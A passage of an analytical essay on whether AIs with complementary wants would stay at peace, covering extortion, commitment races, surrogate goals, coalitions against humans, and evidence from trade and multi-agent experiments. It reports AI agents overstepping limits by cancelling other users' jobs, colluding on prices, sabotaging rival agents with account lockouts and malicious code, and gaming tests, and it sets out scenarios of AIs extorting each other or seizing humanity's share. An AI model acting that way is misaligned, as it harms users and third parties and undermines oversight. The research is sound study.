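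But B can do the same to A. If B is certain to retaliate by burning half of X, then A loses 0.50 by burning Y, whether their demands are complementary or the same. B also loses less by retaliating when demands are complementary, so A has more reason to expect it. Two AIs that can each destroy what the other wants may therefore deter each other. But if there is any chance that B can't or won't retaliate, A still expects to lose less by carrying out its threat than it would if they had the same tastes.

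One side may also be more vulnerable to threats than the other. An AI that mainly wants its original data centre to run undisturbed makes few demands on others, but what it values most is in one building. A rival that wants computing power in general can spread it over hundreds of sites. The rival can then easily extort the first AI, which has little it can threaten in return.

How much A could gain by threatening B depends on what else they both want. Suppose A values all of X at 0.9 and all of Y at 0.1, B values them the other way round, and each owns half of both. A threatens to burn B's half of Y unless B hands over its half of X. B should give in, since its half of X is worth only 0.05 to it and its half of Y is worth 0.45. A ends up with 0.95 and B with 0.45. But A could have had 0.9 by trading its half of Y for B's half of X, so the threat gains A only 0.05 more than trade would.

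Threats are more tempting if the two also compete for something. Suppose A already has X, B already has Y, and they are about to split evenly a stock of computing power worth 0.4 to each. By threatening half of Y, A can demand all of the computing power. B loses 0.2 by giving in and 0.45 by refusing. The most dangerous combination may therefore be one shared want, which gives A something to extort, and one different want, which lets A make the threat at little loss to itself.

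A threat that would do little harm to the threatener can leave its victim worse off than no bargaining would. In an example from *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023), two players would each get 3 without an agreement, but one can threaten an action that would lower its own payoff by 1 and the other's by 6. If that threat replaces the peaceful outcome as the starting point for Nash's bargaining rule, the threatener gets 4.75 and the victim gets 2.5, whereas each would get 4 without the threat. Treutlein notes that this assumes the threatener can commit itself to an action that hurts it, and that rational agents should perhaps refuse to give in to such coercion.

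### Why a few executed threats could matter so much

In Forethought's essay on trade between moral views, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources. Whatever he does, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. In an ordinary trade, neither party has reason to think this about the other.

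They argue that such threats could cancel most of the value of the future, even if the parties rarely carried them out. This depends on how much bad outcomes count relative to good ones. Suppose carrying out threats uses 1 per cent of all resources. If those resources do as much harm as they could have done good, the world loses about 2 per cent of its value. If they do 100 times as much harm, they cancel everything achieved with the other 99 per cent. If they do about 40 times as much, they cancel the gain from trade in the two-resource example, where trade raises each party's payoff from 0.5 to 0.9.

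Such ratios are possible on moral views that give suffering much more weight than happiness, or if some harms take far fewer resources to produce than any good that could make up for them. A similar problem arises on a view that counts good and bad separately and limits the value of good things but not the badness of bad things. Once the good has reached its limit, no further good can offset an executed threat. But if a view with an upper limit weighs good and bad together, and doesn't give the bad much extra weight, a few executed threats would matter little.

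Extortion can do damage even if nobody carries out a threat. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people with good values may be less willing to make threats, and so could lose most of their resources to people who make them. They also doubt that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats. They say they haven't studied the issue in depth, and they don't estimate how often threats would be carried out.

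### Demands that turn out to be incompatible

If A and B could predict each other perfectly, A would make only the threats that B would give in to and would never have to carry one out. Threats become destructive when someone guesses wrong. This can happen, for example, when each side commits to a course of action before learning what the other has done.

Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that AIs that care only about consequences have a reason to commit themselves as early as possible. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. The first to throw out their steering wheel wins, because the other driver can then only swerve or crash. If both do this at the same time, they crash. Waiting to learn more would be better for both drivers together, but each does better by committing first.

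Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each commit to punishing bullies but define bullying differently. One defines it as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution would give, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. Years later they meet and fight an all-out war.

Complementary demands can make this disagreement more likely. The two rules agree if A and B have the same tastes and linear values. But if their demands are complementary and A has a 90 per cent chance of winning a war, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives A all of X and about a fifth of Y, while the other rule gives A only X. That fifth is worth 0.02 to A and 0.2 to B. If A has committed to demanding it and B to refusing, they will fight. A war that destroys a fifth of everything gives A an expected 0.72 instead of at least 0.9, and B 0.08 instead of at least 0.70. Larger gains from trade make such a war more wasteful but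 don't prevent it.

AIs that discuss which rule is fairer face another bargaining problem, because each rule favours one side, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*. Even people learn different standards of fairness. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to split a sum of money, and neither gets anything if the other refuses. The article cites research in which Western students' average offers were usually 42–48 per cent, while average offers in 15 small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 per cent. It suggests that developers should settle on a rule early, while they still don't know whose AI each rule would favour.

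*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) gives an example in which two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource before either can check what the other has done. Each could have included an escape clause, promising to lower its demand if the two clashed. But an AI known to back down gives its rival a reason to demand more, so each may prefer to leave the clause out.

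Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem. People mostly avoid ruinous threats, but he argues that an AI could make a devastating commitment just by changing its code, and that some AIs may be harder to retaliate against than people are. Others expect very capable AIs to deal with the problem easily. The 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* makes that case, but its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw. The author still thinks the proposed solution could stop a small overlap between two demands from escalating into a disaster.

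### Making failed bargains less destructive

If AIs can't always avoid conflict, they might still make it less harmful. An AI could adopt a surrogate goal, an otherwise pointless goal that draws threats away from what it really cares about. Caspar Oesterheld proposed this idea in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*.

Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* describes a case in which Alice fears death threats from Bob. She changes her goals so that she cares even more about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres in diameter than about staying alive. Bob now does better by threatening to make the sphere. Alice may still pay him, so he can extort as much as before. But if she refuses and he carries out the threat, he makes a harmless metal ball and Alice stays alive.

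For this to work, Bob has to believe that Alice's goals have really changed, and the sphere has to be about as easy to threaten as her life. An easier target invites more extortion, but if the sphere is much harder to threaten, Bob may keep threatening her life or punish her for making the change. In the two-resource example, A loses 0.05 by burning half of Y, so B would want a surrogate that A could attack for about the same loss or slightly less. B may not know A's losses that precisely, and Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* lists private information as one of two main obstacles.

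Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) developed a more general version of the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. A safe Pareto improvement does this no matter how the parties would otherwise have bargained, so they don't have to agree on what is fair or who would have won.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, illustrate this with a version of Chicken. The players agree in advance to play an improved game instead of the original one:

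| | Original payoffs | Improved payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 each | −2 each |
| One dares and the other swerves | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| Both swerve | 3 each | 4 each |

The extra value comes from the second player's option to concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. The second player would normally never concede, because swerving is always better for it. But 8 is more than the total of 6 that the players share when at least one swerves, so both can gain if the first player pays the second to concede. For example, if the first player dares and the second swerves in the improved game, the second concedes and receives a payment of 3, leaving the first with 5 and the second with 3. If both dare, they use a lottery that makes them crash with probability 5/12 and swerve otherwise.

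Each payoff in the improved game is half the original payoff plus 2.5, so the players have no reason to change how they play. In both games, a player should dare only if it thinks the probability that the other will swerve is at least five-sixths.

Making the crash less harmful while leaving the other payoffs unchanged could backfire. If each player lost 2 instead of 9 in a crash, each would dare once it was 60 per cent sure that the other would swerve. If each player randomised so that the other did equally well by daring or swerving, they would crash in 16 per cent of games instead of about 3 per cent, and the average payoff would fall from 2.67 to 2.2.

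Complementary demands probably make safe improvements easier to find, because some outcomes then give the parties more total value to share. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that safe improvements exist in nearly every game whose total payoff isn't fixed, if the players can also make contracts with outsiders that depend on the result. In randomly generated games, safe improvements were much more common and larger when players could pay each other than under earlier methods.

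### Would AIs adopt them?

An agreement that benefits everyone can still fail if each party fears that signing it would weaken its position. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies this problem for programs that can read each other's code. In the paper's example, two AI assistants choose among three meeting times. The first is worth 3 to one side and 1 to the other, the second reverses these values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its own favourite, there is no meeting and both get nothing.

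Each side could instead use a program that works out whether the original demands would clash. If they would clash and both programs propose the same improvement, both accept it and meet at the third time. Otherwise, each sticks to its original demand. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each side is at least as well off using some program of this kind, provided that side is certain others won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate.

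The two sides might still propose different improvements, so in a second version, each program lists all the improvements it would accept, and its list can depend on the other program. Under similar assumptions, each side does at least as well if its list guarantees each of them the lowest payoff that side could get from any efficient outcome, meaning one that allows no Pareto improvement. In the meeting example, that payoff is 1 for each side.

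This result guarantees a party only what it would get by surrendering completely. In the two-resource example, A has some use for Y, so giving A everything is efficient and the guarantee gives B nothing. If A had no use for Y and B had none for X, the only efficient outcome would give X to A and Y to B, and the guarantee would give both sides all they wanted. The result therefore protects a party best when its rival has no interest in what that party wants, and even a slight interest is enough to remove the protection.

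A further difficulty, discussed in DiGiovanni's 2026 agenda, is that an AI may demand more from the start if it expects a mild outcome when bargaining fails. Its rival might therefore accept a safe improvement only if the AI can prove that its demands don't depend on whether the rival takes part. Even that may not be enough, because an AI that demands 60 per cent whether or not its rival takes part might have demanded only 50 per cent if it had known in advance that the rival would refuse.

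The results also assume that the parties choose their programs simultaneously and can check exactly how each would have responded to other programs. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies commitments that others can verify only afterwards, which may be more realistic.

DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use safe improvements by default, but worries that early decisions could rule them out. For example, if a developer forbade its AI to change its goals without human approval, and a war then killed everyone who could give it, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. In his experience, current models are mostly poor at reasoning about these ideas, and he plans to test whether they recommend commitments that would rule out safe improvements. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) describes a February workshop on how AI companies could make adoption more likely. So far,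 these remedies are mostly theory and research plans.

### Two against one

If there is a third AI, C, the gains from trade between A and B can endanger it. Suppose all three are equally strong, any two would certainly defeat the third, and each war destroys a fifth of the resources. In peace, C keeps a third of each resource, and A and B divide the rest according to their preferences if their demands are complementary. The table shows A's payoff.

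| | A and B have the same tastes | A and B have complementary demands |
|---|---|---|
| Peace among all three | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| A and B defeat C and share what survives | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| A and B defeat C and then fight each other | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Defeating C raises A's payoff by 20 per cent in both cases, so complementary demands don't make the conquest itself proportionally more profitable. The cases differ in whether A and B can trust each other afterwards. If they have the same tastes, A would gain by turning on B whenever its chance of winning was above 62.5 per cent, which a surprise attack might give it. If both expect the alliance to end in an evenly matched war, each expects a payoff of only 0.32 from attacking C, slightly less than it already has, so they leave C alone.

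If A and B have complementary demands, A wouldn't turn on B even if it were certain to win, because it would get 0.64 instead of the 0.72 it gets from peace. Each can therefore trust the other not to attack after C is gone, which makes their alliance against C more credible.

C could try to prevent the attack by giving up all but a fifth of each resource, which would leave A and B as well off as attacking would. But C might prefer to break up the alliance. Suppose C values X and Y equally and offers to help A defeat B. A would get all of the surviving X and a quarter of the surviving Y, worth 0.74 to it, and C would get the rest of Y, worth 0.30. A and C would both do better than if C had given up resources to A and B. B would then have reason to make A or C a better offer.

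Game theorists describe this kind of instability using the core, the set of outcomes that no group could abandon to make all its members better off. Suppose all three AIs have the same tastes and allies can trust each other. Any two can take 0.8 of the total, so a stable peace must give every pair at least 0.8. The three pairs' shares then add up to at least 2.4. This counts each AI twice, so the three AIs need at least 1.2 between them, but there is only 1 to divide, and the core is empty. Any two of these AIs would have a bargaining range if they were alone, but no division among all three is safe from every alliance. The core would contain a peaceful division only if war destroyed at least a third of everything, or if allies expected to fight over the spoils.

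Even a stable outcome may leave someone out. In an example from Treutlein, three players each get 3 if they act alone. If all three cooperate, Nash's rule gives the first two 4.33 each and the third 5.67. But the first two can get 5 each by cooperating only with each other, because the third gains a lot from their help and can do little for them. That outcome is stable, and it leaves the third player with 3. Treutlein is writing about cooperation between agents too far apart to affect each other, so no fighting is involved, but the same reasoning applies to any party that has little to offer.

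### People as the third party

Humanity may be that party. People's influence in a coalition would depend on whether the AIs want human help against each other.

Suppose people hold 5 per cent of each resource, and two AIs split the rest equally. A war between the AIs would destroy a fifth of everything. People are weak, but because the AIs are equally strong, human support would decide the war. If the AIs have the same tastes, each has 47.5 per cent of the resources in peace. With human help, A could defeat B and control the surviving 80 per cent, so it could offer people as much as 32 per cent of the world's original resources and still come out ahead. B would have reason to make a rival offer.

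If the AIs have complementary demands, A already has 95 per cent of X, which is worth 0.855 to it. Conquering everything would be worth at most 0.8, so A wouldn't want human help even if people asked for nothing in return. People lose their bargaining power because the AIs have no reason to fight each other.

The AIs might also cooperate against people. If a joint attack destroyed only 1 per cent of all resources, seizing the human share would raise each AI's payoff by about 4 per cent, whatever their tastes. AIs with the same tastes might hold back from attacking for fear of what the other would do next, while AIs with complementary demands would have less reason to fear each other.

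People would be safer if they mainly wanted something that neither AI could use, as in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where two of the AIs care little for Earth. They would also be safer if they could still do serious damage when attacked, or if one of the AIs cared about them. Otherwise, harmony between the AIs makes a war that kills people less likely, but it could also remove the influence people get from rivalry between AIs and leave them with nothing to bargain with.

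## What evidence there is from states and from AI agents

The earlier examples show how A and B would act given particular wants and strengths. Nobody can yet check those examples against several powerful AIs, so the evidence comes from states and current AI agents. Economists and political scientists have tested for more than four decades whether trade keeps states at peace, and AI researchers have recently begun to study how agents with different goals behave in a shared environment.

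### Do states that trade more fight less?

Polachek (1980) ran the first statistical test on a fairly large data set, covering 30 countries over ten years, and found that the pairs that traded most were the least hostile. On average, twice as much trade went with 20 per cent less hostility. This supports the optimist's third premise, that the gains from trade make agreement worth more than taking.

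Many later studies agreed, but in 1996 the political scientist Katherine Barbieri reported that countries that traded more also had more conflict. *Make Trade Not War?* (Martin, Mayer and Thoenig, 2008) points out that her analysis leaves out distance. Countries that are close together trade more and also have more to fight about, such as borders and ethnic minorities.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose trade lowers the risk of conflict between any two countries by a fifth, but most neighbouring pairs trade heavily and most distant pairs don't.

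| | Little trade | Much trade |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | 20 pairs, 10% fight | 80 pairs, 8% fight |
| Distant countries | 80 pairs, 1% fight | 20 pairs, 0.8% fight |
| All pairs | 2.8% fight | 6.6% fight |

On its own, the bottom row suggests that trade more than doubles the risk. But distance may not explain all of Barbieri's result. *Trade in the shadow of war* (Thoenig, 2024), a survey of the field, reports that a few other early studies also found no sign that trade kept the peace.

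A second difficulty is reverse causation. War disrupts trade, so countries at war would trade less even if trade did nothing to prevent war. Using records from 1870 to 1997, the economists Reuven Glick and Alan Taylor estimated that trade between countries at war falls by 85 per cent and takes about ten years to recover. Martin and colleagues, whose data start in 1950 and include minor clashes, put the fall at about 38 per cent. Milder quarrels also reduce trade. France's opposition to the Iraq war cut its trade with the United States by about 9 per cent, although there was no prospect of war between them. In *Bilateral Conflict Risk and Trade*, Aizenman, Desbordes and Saadaoui (2026) find that armed conflict and hostility over trade both reduce trade substantially, while routine diplomacy has no effect.

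Firms may also cut back on trade when they see a war coming. Trade would then fall before the war even if trading did nothing to prevent it. In one version of their analysis, Martin and colleagues found that trade dropped below its usual level up to three years before a conflict, so they compared each year's conflicts with trade four years earlier.

### Trade with a rival and trade with everyone else

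Martin and colleagues argue that trade can make war either more or less likely. Trade between two countries gives each something to lose by fighting the other. But if both also trade widely with the rest of the world, each can more easily replace what it would lose.

The condition for taking is pR − K > G, where G is what A would give up by attacking B. If trade with B is worth 0.4 to A, but other suppliers could replace three quarters of it, G is only 0.1.

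They tested this with nearly 224,000 yearly observations of country pairs from 1950 to 2000. They counted any militarised dispute, from a display of force to a full-scale war, and allowed for distance, alliances, democracy and many other differences. They then estimated how likely a dispute would have been in 2000 between countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart if their trade had stayed at its 1970 level.

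| Level of trade | Chance of a militarised dispute in 2000 |
|---|---|
| Actual trade in 2000 | 4.46% |
| Trade with each other as in 1970 | 4.81% |
| Trade with everyone else as in 1970 | 3.41% |
| Both as in 1970 | 3.67% |

Growing trade between neighbours lowered the risk of conflict, but their growing trade with other countries raised it by more, so the risk rose by about a fifth overall. For countries more than 2,000 kilometres apart, the effects were tiny.

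The evidence for the harmful effect is stronger, because that effect held up in nearly every version of the analysis, while the peaceful effect of trade between the pair was often too weak to distinguish from chance. The peaceful effect disappeared when Martin and colleagues compared each pair only with itself at other times. They attribute this to poor trade records for countries in conflict. The peaceful effect was also small, since the typical pair of neighbours more than doubled its trade over those 30 years, but this lowered the risk by only about 7 per cent.

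Complementary demands may do less to prevent conflict in a world with many powerful AIs. They give A a reason to spare B only if A would struggle to find another partner. The more AIs there are, the more easily A can find one, and the more easily it can find a buyer for whatever it seizes.

But trade with outsiders doesn't always make war more likely. *Atlantic Trade and the Decline of Conflict in Europe*, by Ahsan, Panza and Song, studies the growth of Atlantic trade between the mid-17th and early 19th centuries. To separate the effect of trade from that of politics, they used changes in winds and tropical cyclones, which helped or hindered shipping. They estimate that Atlantic trade lowered the chance of a conflict breaking out within Europe by about 14 per cent, from a starting level of 2.3 per cent. One reason they give is that countries that went to war risked losing their Atlantic trade.

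After 1950, by contrast, a war between two countries hardly changed their trade with other countries. Both findings fit the rule that trade deters a war only if the war would interrupt it. If a war between AIs would damage the cables and power grids they use to deal with third parties, those dealings could also deter them from fighting.

Trade also seems to affect how heavily countries arm. Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Yotov's 2020 model predicts that rivals will spend less on weapons if they trade with each other, but that trade with a friendly third country can make them spend more. In data from 67 countries between 1986 and 1999, the effect of trade on military spending did depend on whether the partner was a rival or a friend. Thoenig also describes a study of 181 countries by Seitz and colleagues, which found that when trade between two countries becomes cheaper, both cut their defence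 spending and other countries then cut theirs. In the study's simulations, the worldwide savings were worth about as much as the direct benefits of the trade.

### A better answer to reverse causation

To find out whether trade itself prevents conflict, researchers need a change in trade that politics didn't cause. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The "Peace Dividend" of International Trade*, found one in the spread of air freight. Their data cover 1962 to 2014.

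Cheaper flights helped some pairs of countries much more than others. A ship from Lithuania to Iraq travels 14,000 kilometres, but the direct air route is less than 3,000. Germany and Norway already had a short sea route, so aviation made little difference to them. If conflict fell most between the pairs that aviation brought closer, trade is a more likely cause than political friendship.

*How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS that one of the economists co-wrote, reports that doubling the trade between two countries lowers their chance of militarised conflict by roughly 30 per cent. The economists got the same result when they studied the opening of Soviet airspace in 1985, which suddenly shortened flights between western Europe and east Asia. Governments whose countries traded more were also less likely to see each other as threatening rivals.

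According to figures Thoenig gives for 1816 to 2014, countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart had a militarised dispute in about 1.9 per cent of years. If each year's risk is independent, the chance of at least one dispute in 50 years is 61 per cent. Lowering the yearly risk by 30 per cent would reduce that chance to 49 per cent, a large benefit that would still leave plenty of conflict.

The evidence is also mostly about smaller clashes, because states have fought fewer than 150 wars with each other since 1815, too few for precise estimates. Planes carry students, tourists and diplomats as well as goods, so some of the effect may come from people getting to know one another. Trade might not make AIs friendlier in the same way.

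### Prizes, expectations and institutions

Studies of trade measure something like G, what the parties would lose if they stopped trading. They provide little evidence about R, the value of what one side could seize. In 2015, Caselli, Morelli and Rohner studied R using data on how far oilfields lie from borders. They found that two countries are more likely to fight if one has oil near their border. If both have oil, conflict is more likely when one country's oil is much closer to the border than the other's.

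This difference in what countries own makes war more likely. An oilfield near the border is easier to capture, so it raises p as well as offering a valuable R. Between AIs, the equivalent might be a data centre that a rival could take over remotely and use.

Trade can also make the things people fight over more valuable. Thoenig describes a study of 27 developing countries in which trade agreements with rich countries raised both output and political violence in places well suited to the crops the agreements covered. Another study found more intense local conflict in parts of Africa where multinational companies were active, especially in industries that need a lot of land. These conflicts took place within countries, so they are only an analogy, but they give a reason not to assume that creating more wealth always reduces the motive to fight over it.

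Expectations about future trade may matter more than current trade. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that dependence on trade promotes peace when leaders expect the trade to continue, and promotes war when they expect to lose it. A country that relies on imported oil and fears an embargo has a reason to seize oilfields while it still can. A was in a similar position in the two-round example, where it stayed at peace only if it expected to keep some of the gains from trade after B grew stronger.

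Depending on a rival can make war less likely, but it can also weaken the more dependent side in negotiations. Thoenig simulated relations between Russia and Ukraine with a model that combines trade and bargaining. As Ukraine traded less with Russia, its estimated loss from a major war fell from 18 per cent of consumption in the mid-1990s to less than 9 per cent in 2018. The estimated chance that the two would settle a dispute peacefully was 100 per cent until 2014 and 94 per cent in 2018. But the concessions Ukraine would have had to make also shrank, from 4.6 per cent of consumption in 1999 to 1 per cent. The model deliberately leaves out political motives, so these figures don't explain the war that followed.

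The fourth premise, that parties can find agreements and keep them, has some support from research on trade agreements. Using data from 1950 to 1991, the economist Vincent Vicard found that deep agreements, such as customs unions and common markets, reduced the chance that a dispute would escalate into war by about two thirds, even after allowing for how much the countries traded. Neither ordinary free trade agreements nor the amount of trade between the two countries had a similar effect.

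One explanation is that deep agreements bring officials together regularly, so each government learns more about what the other wants and will tolerate. If so, being able to exchange reliable information may matter more than how much the parties gain from trade. Another study found that trade agreements made conflict less likely between members but more likely between members and outsiders, as we would expect if harmony between two parties endangers a third.

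### Why trade is a poor measure of complementary demands

Countries that want the same things can still trade heavily, because one may be better at making a product or buyers may like variety. In Martin and colleagues' model, people everywhere have the same tastes and gain from trade because they enjoy a wide range of goods. So if trade does promote peace, that effect doesn't depend on complementary demands.

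If A and B each already hold what they want, trade statistics would show zero trade between them, the same as for two bitter enemies. Some of the heaviest trade may be in complementary goods, such as chips and electricity, which both sides need.

The volume of trade doesn't measure the gains from it. A country that could buy the same goods elsewhere for 1 per cent more would lose very little if a large flow of trade stopped. Polachek, Chang and Robst (1999), in *Liberalism and Interdependence*, examine how the gains from trade depend on tariffs, foreign aid, shared borders and the relative size of the two countries.

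A study of South Asian towns by the economist Saumitra Jha is closer to what the optimist has in mind. Between 1850 and 1950, towns that had been medieval trading ports were five times less prone to Hindu–Muslim riots than other towns. From 1950 to 1995, riots were still half as likely there. Jha argues that Muslim merchants could give their Hindu neighbours access to overseas markets, which the neighbours could neither copy nor seize. In the terms used here, G was large and R was close to zero.

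The two communities differed more in what they could provide than in what they wanted, so even this case does not directly test whether complementary demands reduce conflict. The effect also lasted long after Europeans had ended Muslim dominance of overseas trade, which suggests that habits and local institutions kept the peace after the original motive weakened. Nobody knows whether AIs would form similar habits or institutions.

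### Can AI agents find and complete a deal?

In experiments with AI agents, researchers can choose what each party wants. In 2022, Johanson and colleagues at DeepMind trained simple agents to gather and eat fruit in a simulated world. Some were better at gathering apples but preferred bananas, and others were the opposite. The agents learned to barter, and their prices responded to local supply and demand. This supports the second premise, that different demands create gains from trade. But the simulation completed an exchange automatically when two offers matched, so the agents never had to trust each other.

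In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents bought and sold real goods for the company's employees over Slack. They posted items, made offers and closed deals without checking with the people they represented. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time, but only one determined who got what. In two versions, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5. The agents could only offer, accept or decline, so the market couldn't show whether they would rather trade for goods than take them.

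Agents do much worse when they have to share a resource without clear rules. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams in which every user had a separate agent against a single coordinator that served everyone. It used up to five models in 77 scenarios, usually with 20 runs of each. The users' requests competed but left room for useful compromises, so the study mainly tests the fourth premise.

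In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In another, four programmers needed to get their changes tested and merged before a release. In a third, agents at a fully booked clinic had to find urgent appointments and rebook the patients they displaced. The table shows how two Claude models did when the separate agents could message each other.

| Setting and measure | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
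|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget, share of best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release, share of best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic, share of cases fully resolved | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

The separate agents achieved only 7 and 2 per cent of the best possible value in the computing setting when they could not send messages. Communication therefore helped a great deal, but even with it, teams captured less than half as much value as a coordinator did.

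Much of the trouble had simpler causes than those bargaining theory describes. As the computing teams grew from 4 to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. In a fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips, and one user had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The request nearly always went to the agent that placed the final order, but that agent had received it in time in only 47 to 67 per cent of cases. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 cases and blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73 per cent succeeded, compared with 46 per cent when they reran them without this block.

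In more than half of this study's runs with Claude teams, at least one agent also made a claim about a person that its information didn't support. Making such claims is different from misstating one's priorities to get a better deal, and the study doesn't establish that it made the results worse.

Agents in the computing setting could also take resources from other users by cancelling or shrinking their jobs without permission. GPT and Qwen agents did so between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average, Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more total value than other runs of the same scenario, though presumably not for the users whose jobs were affected. Current models therefore differ greatly in how readily they take resources from others, even when they have the same instructions and opportunities.

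The coordinator is a little like the joint successor that A and B might build. It did better than separate agents, but merging wasn't the only solution. Claude teams of four or eight beat the coordinator when an extra agent led them and ranked jobs by value. But the researchers supplied that rule, and AIs with different goals would first have to agree on whose jobs were most valuable.

Agents can fail to share what they know even when they all want the same result. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of four agents had to choose between two options, with some of the decisive facts known only to individual members. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Rivals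 with a motive to keep secrets would probably find it harder to pool what they know.

### What happens when promises are binding

Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, gave learning agents a solution to the commitment problem. In their games, each agent proposes its own next action, sees all the proposals, and then decides whether to commit to the joint plan. If everyone commits, the environment makes them carry it out; otherwise, they all choose freely.

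Suppose two agents get 3 each if they cooperate and 1 each if they both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Without commitments, each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. With commitments, an agent that refuses a plan to cooperate can't exploit the other, because the other is then free to cheat too. It gets 1 by refusing and 3 by committing. Zhu and colleagues prove that mutual cooperation becomes a stable outcome that is better for both agents than the alternatives. In more complicated games, their agents learned to make such commitments and earned more than agents trained by several earlier methods.

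This supports the fourth premise if AIs have a reliable way to bind themselves to promises. It doesn't make such a method easier to build, because the environment enforced every promise.

### Does variety among agents help?

Copies of the same model often make the same choice, which can cause problems when a resource is limited. In one Anthropic experiment, agents competing for a system with limited capacity sent it 2.4 million job requests, of which it accepted 117.

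Even an arbitrary difference between agents can reduce crowding. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports a test in which nine agents chose where to send their requests and could together complete up to eight jobs. In some groups the agents' prompts contained no number, in some all nine agents got the same number, and in others each agent got a different number.

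| Average jobs completed | No number | Same number | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |

The numbers didn't change how popular the main option was overall. Agents with the same number probably tended to make the same choice, so some groups crowded that option and others left it underused. Another model, Haiku, chose the main option whatever numbers it got. The agents that benefited had different inputs but the same goals, so this is at most indirect evidence that differences prevent clashes.

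Studies that vary the agents' values are less encouraging. *Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a community of 25 GPT-4o agents that worked in three factories and each had to consume about one unit of resources a day to survive. Resources were scarce because the factories could at first produce at most 25 units a day. Agents could give resources away or attack each other. The researchers used prompts to strengthen or remove particular values.

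Removing benevolence or concern for security from every agent made the population collapse quickly. Strengthening the desire for power kept it low. In tests of mixed communities, the population generally did better as more agents held benevolent values, whereas the mixed communities should have done best if variety itself prevented conflict. The results changed abruptly once about a quarter of the agents lacked benevolence.

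What the agents valued mattered more than how much their values differed. Instrumental convergence would lead us to expect this, because every agent needed the same resource to survive. With only one resource, different values could not produce complementary demands. Zhang and colleagues also measured population rather than the number of attacks, so some of the losses may have come from poor cooperation.

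Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Dynamics of Multi-Agent LLM Communities Driven by Value Diversity*, studied groups of 4, 10 and 30 agents that all ran on one Llama model. The agents acquired their values from stories about ethical dilemmas, talked for 25 rounds and then proposed rules for their community. Groups with varied values kept those values more steadily and proposed more original rules, but extreme variety made the groups unstable. Because the agents had nothing to fight over, the study is better evidence about how different AIs might write rules than about whether they would obey them.

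Agents that get on well can still harm others. Anthropic asked three to eight agents to sell goods at a profit. When they could talk privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and one explained that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". They matched each other's prices even without a private channel. The lack of price competition hurt buyers, and peace among AIs could similarly hurt people.

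### A small war between AI agents

Another of Anthropic's experiments comes closest to a real conflict. Three copies of the same Claude model had four hours to convert the same program to a new programming language, but each had instructions to use a different one. None knew about the others at first. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each model.

Each agent soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival processes, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work. Most runs with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either ended by force or never reached a settlement, while 98 per cent of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

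Truces became possible when agents realised that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't simply hostile. In several Mythos 5 runs, they agreed to compare the three versions and keep the one that performed best. The losers then gave up their tasks, even though they could have gone on fighting. But one agent, working in the language Rust, looked for tests that would seem neutral and still favour Rust.

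These results bear mainly on the fourth premise. The three agents had the same training and presumably reasoned in much the same way, but they still misjudged each other. More capable models usually reached a settlement, though some Mythos agents locked their rivals out before settling. Anthropic concludes that greater capability doesn't by itself make agents more cooperative.

The experiment can't show whether complementary demands would have reduced conflict, because the agents' goals were directly opposed. Only one language could win, so the prize was close to indivisible. The experiment had no comparison group in which, say, one agent cared about the language and another only about the program's speed.

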